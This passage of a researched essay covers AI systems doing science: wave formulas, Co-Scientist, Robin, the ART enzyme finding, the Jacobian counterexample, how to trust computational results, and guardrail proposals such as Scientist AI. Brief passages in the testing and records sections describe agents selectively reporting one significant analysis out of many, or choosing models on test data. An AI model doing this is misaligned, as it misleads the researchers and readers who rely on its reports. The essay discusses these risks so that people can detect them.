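Symbolic regression did no better. The researchers gave PySR and four other programs 750 data points, several times as many as the agents had used, and none recovered the five-wave formula. Two of the programs used language models. All five looked for a formula with a low average error on a fixed table of data, whereas an agent can ask for a new calculation at the point where two candidate formulas disagree. The researchers didn't test versions of symbolic regression that choose their own data.

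### A team with a separate checker

An agent that builds a formula and also chooses its tests may make the same assumption in both, so the researchers set up teams of three agents. Two "student" agents worked on different parts of the problem and recorded their formulas and failures in a shared file. A lead agent wrote its own code to check the results, picked test points from regions the students hadn't used, and turned each failure into a task for the next round.

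Without any hint, a team of Claude agents and a team of Codex agents each found the complete formula, which none of the six agents working alone had done. The Claude team's lead agent confirmed the formula on 142 points, 95 of them outside the simplest region.

The separate checker may not fully explain the teams' better results. The Codex team made 379 tool calls, against 52 for the single Codex agent, and nobody tested a single agent with that many calls and a checking phase. After seeing where the single agents went wrong, the researchers also required the teams to run tests aimed at those gaps. A team looking for a formula that nobody knows would have to think of such tests itself.

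The next problem was of that kind. No compact formula was known for six waves, three of each sign. A team of Claude agents worked on it for about 14 hours, which cost roughly $350. In the fifth round, a failed test showed that the formula was missing corrections for pairs of boundaries, and the students added them. The corrected formula matched exact values at 140 random points in 58 regions. The researchers later sampled many more points and counted 332 regions, so the team had tested only about a sixth of them. The formula held in all 328 regions where the exact code gives an answer, and people have since verified it. Nobody has extended it to seven or more waves.

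People chose this problem, wrote the exact code and supplied the earlier formula, and the agents found a new expression. In both wave problems, an agent could check a guess within seconds and at almost no cost. The same is true of much of mathematics, where AI systems have recently settled several famous questions, some with machine-checked proofs. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

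### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google announced Co-Scientist in February 2025. It consists of several agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. The ranking works like a chess league. Two hypotheses meet in a simulated debate, and the winner's rating goes up. With R₁ and R₂ as the ratings, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their debates. A high rating shows that a hypothesis persuades the language models that judge the debates. It doesn't show that the hypothesis is true, so Google's partners took some of the suggestions into the laboratory. They found, for instance, that some existing drugs the system had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. People set the goals, selected which proposals to test and ran the experiments.

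In the best-known case, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that spread like viruses had reached many species of bacteria. Their experiments, which they hadn't yet published, had shown that these pieces build their own shells but take tails from a range of viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was essentially their answer.

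That is a good check, because the system couldn't have looked up the result. But the group had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist had access to that paper. The remaining step was to see that tails from several viruses would let the DNA enter several species. Scientists have long made discoveries by linking published facts. As King recounts, Don Swanson connected separate bodies of research in 1986 to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder.

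Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also used experimental results to decide what to do next. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells and gave Robin the data. One drug worked, so Robin suggested measuring which genes it switched on, and then proposed a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

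Robin went from hypothesis to experiment to a new hypothesis, with people doing the laboratory work. The evidence for ripasudil is an effect on cultured cells, which doesn't show whether the drug would help a patient.

General-purpose models have since taken on similar work. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude designed small proteins that stick to chosen targets, as antibodies do. People wrote what they knew about running such a project into one long prompt, but didn't specify where on a target the protein should attach or what its sequence should be. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside laboratories tested the proteins. Lab testing is a stricter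 check than a debate between language models, because a protein either sticks to its target or doesn't. It confirms that the designs work but doesn't explain why.

### The enzyme system with repeats

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

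The scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to people.

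An agent made the discovery during a detour. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". After working out how many repeats there were, the agent checked whether they matched any system that biologists had already described, and looked for earlier reports in published papers. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A conventional search program sorts sequences by features listed beforehand, so it would probably have missed a pattern that wasn't on the list.

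The system, called ART, has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists found that the phage copies the row into separate short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these short RNAs made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function. But the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART is for.

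Biologists already knew of the enzyme. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on the repeats and the partner gene, and that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, disputes that claim. He says his unpublished doctoral work describes "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't prove that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" implies. Because his work is unpublished, outsiders can't yet compare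 it with Anthropic's finding.

If Mestre and Claude found the pattern independently, that is further evidence that it is real, though it would make Claude's finding less new. If Claude drew on Mestre's work, which nobody has shown, the agents contributed less than Anthropic believes. Either way, only experiments can establish what ART does.

Other biologists object to the emphasis. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, told reporters that such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

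The objection has some merit, because the experts chose the enzyme family, set up the search and decided which leads to test. But nobody told the agent to look for repeats. Experts have little time to read the DNA beside thousands of genes in case something looks odd, and here that reading produced a lead they thought worth testing.

Searches like this one also depend on handling data carefully, because small errors can spoil a result that looks sound. In an article on agents in biology, Anthropic gives the examples of mixing records from two genetic databases and treating part of a virus's genome as the whole.

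### When the evidence goes against a hypothesis

Adam changed its probabilities by a fixed rule after every experiment. A language model has no such rule, so it may or may not revise a hypothesis after a failed test. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine. Robin completed the loop, but its first round produced a drug that worked, so it didn't have to abandon its main idea.

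The wave experiments give more detail, because Zhou and colleagues went through the record of every run.

| Step | Runs that completed it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Found frequencies at which the one-term formula fails | 16 |
| Recognised that different regions need different formulas | 15 |
| Identified all the boundaries between regions | 8 |
| Combined everything into the complete formula | 4 |

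These agents were much better at noticing contrary evidence than at building a new hypothesis from it. In the original session, the researcher told Claude in the third prompt to go back to the failed case. In the teams, the lead agent gave that instruction. The single agents had to decide on their own to continue, and four of the six that were given no hint settled for a formula they knew to be incomplete, though they did not claim that it held everywhere.

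The false hint instead tested whether agents would trust exact calculations over what a person told them. Some did and some didn't, but with one run per agent in each condition, the experiment can't show how common either response is. The false hint also came with bad advice about where to test, which may have caused part of the damage.

### Theories or findings?

The wave formula has some features of a scientific theory. It fits on one line, covers any number of waves, and replaces many separate polynomials with slices of one box. But it follows from equations for fluid motion that physicists already had. The agents found a consequence that people had missed, much as someone could derive Kepler's third law from Newton's laws without proposing a new law of gravitation.

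The biological results are mostly single findings within existing theories. Adam matched genes to reactions in a human-written model of metabolism, Robin proposed a use for a known drug, and Claude's binders are useful objects. Co-Scientist's answer about the tails comes closest to a theory, because it gives a mechanism and has testable consequences. For example, a piece of DNA that can use only one virus's tail should spread to fewer species than one that can use several.

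In each case people also decided what to look for. State of AI, an annual report on the field, says that in one recent discovery by an agent, people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the answers, and judged that the result mattered. King sees a deeper limit in that it is still unresolved, in his view, how a machine could devise concepts its designers never specified, although programs such as AM and EURISKO tried to invent their own in the 1970s and 1980s. Newton's theory needed a concept of force that nobody could have found in a table of planetary positions.

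An isolated finding can still lead to a theory. Biologists first noticed CRISPR in 1987 as an odd set of repeats in a bacterium's DNA, and didn't know what the repeats did. In 2005 several groups saw that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and proposed that bacteria use these stretches as a record of past infections. Two years later, researchers added a stretch matching a virus to a bacterium's DNA, which made the bacterium resistant to that virus. Research on ART is still at the first of these stages.

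## What should be shown before people rely on an AI scientist's result?

Nobody relies on ART yet, because nobody knows what it does. People could act immediately on other results from AI scientists, such as a forecast, a formula or a possible drug, so they first have to decide how much evidence to ask for. Philosophers have debated a similar problem since scientists began to depend on computer simulations. Some think a good record is enough to justify trusting a method, and others think people also need to see how it works.

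### Trusting a method for its record

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process essentially opaque if human limits prevent anyone from knowing all the elements that matter to its result. Nobody can examine every step of a large simulation the way a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. Science therefore needs a way for people to evaluate methods that exceed their abilities.

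Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They use an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup will probably make another, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

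She does need some reason to think it is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis checks whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The method's history shows how often it has succeeded and failed.
- Experts can judge whether the results make sense, though this is weak evidence by itself.

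Each source has to be reliable too. For example, a program that runs Schelling's model of segregation may use a random number generator to arrange the coins at the start. If the generator is faulty, the user can't trust the result, even if the rest of the program is perfect. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

They were writing mainly about simulations, whose equations people choose. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the account to algorithms in general. But a learned model has no equations of its domain to verify it against, and robustness can mislead, as it did when five networks with the same gap in their training data all predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. Much of the case for trusting a learned model therefore depends on its track record.

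If a method has been right in all of 300 independent cases, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 1%, because a method that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record doesn't support the same estimate for other kinds of cases.

### What opacity costs

Humphreys thinks people should stop insisting on transparency where they can't have it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that this is giving up too soon, because opacity makes it harder to find explanations and to detect artifacts, which are results that come from a fault in the method rather than from the world.

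Her main example is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second and software keeps about 100 of them. Some physicists objected to letting a neural network choose which to keep, since they couldn't reconstruct why it discarded a particular collision. A record is little help here, because the collisions the network wrongly discards aren't saved. Physicists could keep a random sample of the discarded collisions, but it would probably not include a rare and important kind.

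Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one run, with particular hardware and data. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, the algorithm and the code are still correct, so only run transparency would reveal the error. Run transparency may also be the easiest kind to get from an AI scientist. Nobody can read the language model's parameters, but a complete log would show which files it opened and which calculations it ran.

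One of Creel's examples also supports the reliabilists. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and discovered coding errors by comparing the outputs, though they needed access to the code to correct them.

### The Ariane 5 rocket

In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after launch and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had failed because a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest number that a 16-bit integer can hold. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

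Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, uses this case to discuss Humphreys's later objection that a single serious error can destroy trust in a method even if it hardly changes the method's success rate. Durán replies that reliability is conditional. The software's record on Ariane 4 justified trusting it only under similar conditions. When conditions change, people should suspend their trust until they have reason to think the method still works.

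This advice is sensible, but somebody has to notice which changes matter. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in many ways, and an engineer would have needed to know how the software stored velocity to see that a faster rocket was a problem. Transparency would have helped her find the fault, but so would testing the software on a simulated Ariane 5 flight, which she could have done without reading any code.

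When a method is used in conditions its record doesn't cover, then, people need either an explanation of why it should still work or a test in those conditions. They rarely have such an explanation for a learned model, so they depend more on tests, like the forecasts of strong cyclones described earlier.

Sometimes nobody thinks of the relevant condition in advance. Durán describes a patient whom the medical software NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. He suggests that doctors and scientists should be able to overrule an algorithm when debate or further checks reveal a problem like this. He acknowledges that this is a partial return to human judgment.

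Reliabilism also gives little guidance when track records are unclear. Under reliabilism, a doctor should defer to a system that is more reliable than she is, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that hospitals already use systems when nobody knows whether the system or the doctor is more reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) adds that judgments of reliability must account for the people using the system and the ethical stakes. A system that is right 70% of the time could be useful for choosing which yeast strain to grow next but dangerous for choosing a patient's treatment.

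### Matching the test to the claim

The evidence people need also depends on what an AI scientist claims to have found.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast | Tests on cases kept out of training, and a comparison with simple baselines | Seven neural networks predicted the effects of changing two genes worse than simple addition did |
| A law | Tests in conditions unlike those that suggested it | T = a^1.5 fits the planets but is wrong about Io by a factor of 32 |
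| A mechanism | Interventions that change the supposed cause | Two genes may be active together because a third controls both |
| A theorem | A proof | A one-term formula for water waves is exact for some frequencies and 32 times too large for others |

Problems often arise when someone uses evidence for one kind of claim to support another. *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, from the research institute Ai2, describes how students at the University of Washington used the institute's AI agent AutoDiscovery, which proposes hypotheses and tests them on existing data. The agent found signs in lithium battery data that routine tests of a battery's health may themselves wear it out. That is a claim about a mechanism, but the evidence was a correlation, which could also appear if people test batteries more often when they already suspect a fault. To find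 out, someone could randomly assign identical batteries to frequent or infrequent testing and see which group ages faster.

Another group of students gave AutoDiscovery 24,000 simulated designs for nuclear reactors. About half of its hypotheses were illogical, and the students found none worth pursuing. On measurements from real reactor experiments, it produced about 15 promising leads. The students concluded that the simulated data had distorted how it judged which results were surprising. A good record on real data would therefore have been a poor guide to its performance on simulations.

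### A counterexample that anyone can check

A mathematical proof is the strongest kind of evidence, because people can check it without trusting whoever produced it. In July 2026 an AI system helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had studied since 1939.

The conjecture is about maps that turn n numbers into n other numbers using polynomials. One example is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

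The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Here it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. If the determinant at a point isn't zero, the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole of F. Tao (2026) states it for complex numbers in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture holds in the example here, because (u, v) → (u − v², v) recovers x and y.

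Levent Alpöge, whom Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* identifies as a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the company's model Claude Fable. Anyone checking it can calculate the determinant, confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and then confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map can't be reversed. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short computer code for the check. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

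Machine-checked proofs followed almost immediately. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map in Isabelle, and others did so in Lean. Both are proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. They can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

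A proof can make a result certain without explaining it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but it leaves open why those combinations have their particular coefficients. Mathematicians can be sure that the conjecture is false even if nobody ever explains the coefficients.

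Empirical science can't offer this certainty. A machine-checked proof could show that Kepler's third law follows from Newton's law of gravitation, but only observations could show that Newton's law holds for planets.

### When test data leaks into training

A test on new data can be misleading if the data aren't really new. Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use helps a model do well on a test. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of leakage and found that it affected 294 papers across 17 fields.

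The simplest kind of data leakage is duplication. Suppose a model is right about 60% of new patients, but 30% of the patients in the test were also in its training data, and it has memorised their answers. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. A less obvious kind comes from inputs that give away the answer. A model could predict high blood pressure very accurately if its input included prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, but it would be useless for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

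Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex learned models did much better than simple logistic regression. All of those papers had leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

AI scientists create further opportunities for leakage. If a test uses published results, the language model may have read the answers during training. An agent can also use the test data to choose a model, for example by trying 50 versions and reporting the one with the best test score. This is leakage even if no test case was in the training data. One remedy is for somebody else to hold the final test data and score the agent's result once. Measurements made after the language model's training ended are better still, because the answers can't have been in its training data.

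### Sixteen true results out of 65

Even a sound test will mislead people if they apply it to enough hypotheses. Suppose an AI scientist proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and its test detects 80% of the true ones but wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. On average, 16 true hypotheses and 49 false ones will pass.

| | True | False | Share of these that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses proposed | 20 | 980 | 2% |
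| Pass the first test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Also pass a second, independent test | About 13 | About 2 | 84% |

Only 16 of the 65 hypotheses that passed the first test are true. As in the no-miracles argument, this share depends heavily on how common true hypotheses were to begin with. If 200 of the 1,000 had been true, 160 true and 40 false hypotheses would have passed, so 80% of those that passed would have been true. If an AI scientist proposes true hypotheses more often, its positive results are therefore more trustworthy, even if the test stays the same.

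Repeating the test on new data removes most false results but also a few true ones. A stricter threshold has a similar effect. If only 0.1% of false hypotheses pass and the test's power drops to 50%, about 10 true hypotheses and one false one will pass.

Readers who see a positive result need to know how many hypotheses the AI scientist tested and how many ways it analyzed each one. If no real effect exists and an agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the probability that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent could report a significant analysis accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out the other 19.

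AutoDiscovery ranks its results by how far they depart from what its model predicted. This draws attention to unexpected findings, but data errors and flukes are often unexpected too. Ai2 says the students had to work out whether each result was a discovery, a coincidence or a problem with the data.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

Scientists often want to see the result of one test before deciding whether to run another. With ordinary methods, this raises the error rate. If a researcher runs up to five tests of a false hypothesis and stops as soon as one is significant at the 5% level, she has a 23% chance of accepting the hypothesis.

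POPPER, which Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues presented in 2025, lets AI agents test hypotheses in sequence while keeping this error under control. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agent works out something measurable that should be true if the hypothesis is true. If gene A controls the production of a protein, for example, people with unusual versions of gene A should tend to have unusual amounts of the protein.
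2. The agent designs and runs a test that could show this consequence to be false. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the consequence doesn't hold.
3. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
4. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it continues until it runs out of tests.

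An e-value is like the payout from a fair bet. Someone stakes $1 on the hypothesis and puts her whole balance into each new test. If the hypothesis is false, her balance won't grow on average, so the probability that it will ever reach $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop whenever she likes and keep the error rate at or below 5%. One standard conversion is

e = 1 / (2√p)

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09. The e-values are 2.5, 5 and 1.67, and the running product goes from 2.5 to 12.5 to 20.8, so the hypothesis passes on the third test. A weak result counts against the hypothesis. If the third p-value had been 0.64, the e-value would have been 0.625 and the product would have fallen from 12.5 to 7.8.

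Huang and colleagues tried POPPER in six domains, including biology and economics, and reported that it kept errors under control. On complex biological hypotheses it performed about as well as human scientists in a tenth of the time.

The guarantee depends on the tests being relevant, and a language model judges whether they are. People with unusual versions of gene A might have unusual amounts of the protein because they also tend to have an unusual version of a neighbouring gene. POPPER could then find a real association and wrongly accept that gene A is responsible. The 5% limit also applies to each hypothesis separately, so a laboratory that ran POPPER on the 980 false hypotheses above could still accept as many as 49 on average. Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 would reduce that to about one at most, but true hypotheses would need much more evidence to pass.

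### Recording what the AI system decided

Readers can correct for mass testing only if they know how many hypotheses the system tested. Current journal rules rarely require authors to report this number. According to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, policies generally require authors to disclose whether they used AI and to take responsibility for everything it produced.

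Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*) that journals should also find out which choices AI shaped. Because AI systems now help decide what researchers study, he proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. Their authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions they had rejected.

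*Disclosure is not documentation* gives a fuller list of what to record, including the task, the tool, the kind of input and how people verified the output. For an AI scientist, the most useful entries would probably be how many hypotheses and analyses it tried, why it dropped any of them, and when it first saw the test data. These records can also show whether a system responds to evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) labels the steps in agents' work as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, which couldn't be done from the final paper alone.

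Others think disclosure rules do more harm than good. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) supports the policy of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which requires authors to describe AI in their methods if they used it to conduct the research, but doesn't otherwise require disclosure. He argues that journals can't enforce disclosure, and that honest authors attract suspicion that dishonest ones avoid by not disclosing. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* adds that a typical writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and that sorting them could take many hours, which might lead some otherwise honest researchers to disclose nothing.

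*Back to Basics* (2026), in The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that journals should ask whether the data are reliable and whether others can reproduce the results, not which prompts the author used. Disclosing AI use is a poor substitute for these checks. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers with an AI disclosure did not reliably share their code or data, even when the disclosure named the tool and described its purpose.

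Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, takes the opposite view for mathematics and argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosures. The International Science Council (2026) takes a middle position in its draft principles, asking for more detail when AI replaces a researcher's decisions than when it gives minor help.

The objections to disclosing help with writing are stronger than the objections to recording an AI scientist's decisions. Using AI to improve a paragraph doesn't change the evidence, but reporting only one of a thousand tests does. Effort is also less of a problem, because the software that runs an agent can log each step automatically. Such a log is better than a summary the agent writes afterwards, which could contain the same mistakes as the research.

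Scientists want to check more than the final answer. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* identifies five dimensions of trust from interviews with 17 scientists: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it used the method they asked for, and which files it opened. The sample was small and came from researchers who had taken part in Ai2's earlier surveys, so it may not represent scientists in general.

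### Illusions of understanding

Good records help only if people read them critically. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. A meteorologist might feel that she understands why a cyclone strengthened when all she has is a correct forecast.
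- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. An AI scientist could test 1,000 hypotheses on a database of gene activity and never consider one that needs a microscope.
- They may think a tool is objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it or produced its training data.

The second illusion could affect a whole field. If most laboratories use similar tools, they may all ask the questions those tools answer well and miss the same mistakes.

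Messeri and Crockett based their warning largely on research about how people think and how scientific communities work, not on measurements of laboratories before and after they adopted AI. People can also learn from AI, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have done. But they had to solve new positions themselves, which would have exposed a false sense of understanding. A scientist who only accepts a system's conclusions never faces such a test. One biologist in Ai2's interviews deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills to teach to future students.

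### Safety proposals that depend on theories

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on theories that people or programs can check. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for observations, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. Unlike the AI scientists described earlier, it would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, or to block another AI system's actions if they are too likely to cause harm.

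Such a guardrail should use several theories at once. Suppose three theories fit the evidence, and someone asks whether releasing a new microbe would cause serious harm.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The overall probability of harm is 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 3.3%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the release, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

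This protection fails if no theory on the list includes the danger, or if the system gives the right theory too low a probability. A neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, since no computer could consider every possible theory, so people would again be relying on a learned model. People could also turn a system without goals into an agent by asking which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer. As with microscope AI, tools for reading networks are still limited, and companies that let AI act directly might get ahead.

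Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to prove that AI systems meet safety requirements. It has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. In this proposal, the world model is a separate description that people can inspect, rather than a representation hidden in a network. For an insulin pump, the world model could be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level, and the verifier would have to prove that the pump's controller keeps it above that level in every situation the equations allow.

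The proof would not cover situations the equations leave out. If the equations omit exercise, a patient who goes for a long run could be in danger even though every step of the proof is correct. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that the pump could switch to a simpler, safer mode when measurements stop matching its predictions. This would help the runner if the pump detected the mismatch soon enough.

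The approach is most promising where a well-tested theory already exists, as it does for electrical circuits. It would be much harder to apply to an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody has equations for how those people would respond, and "harm" is hard to define precisely enough for a proof.
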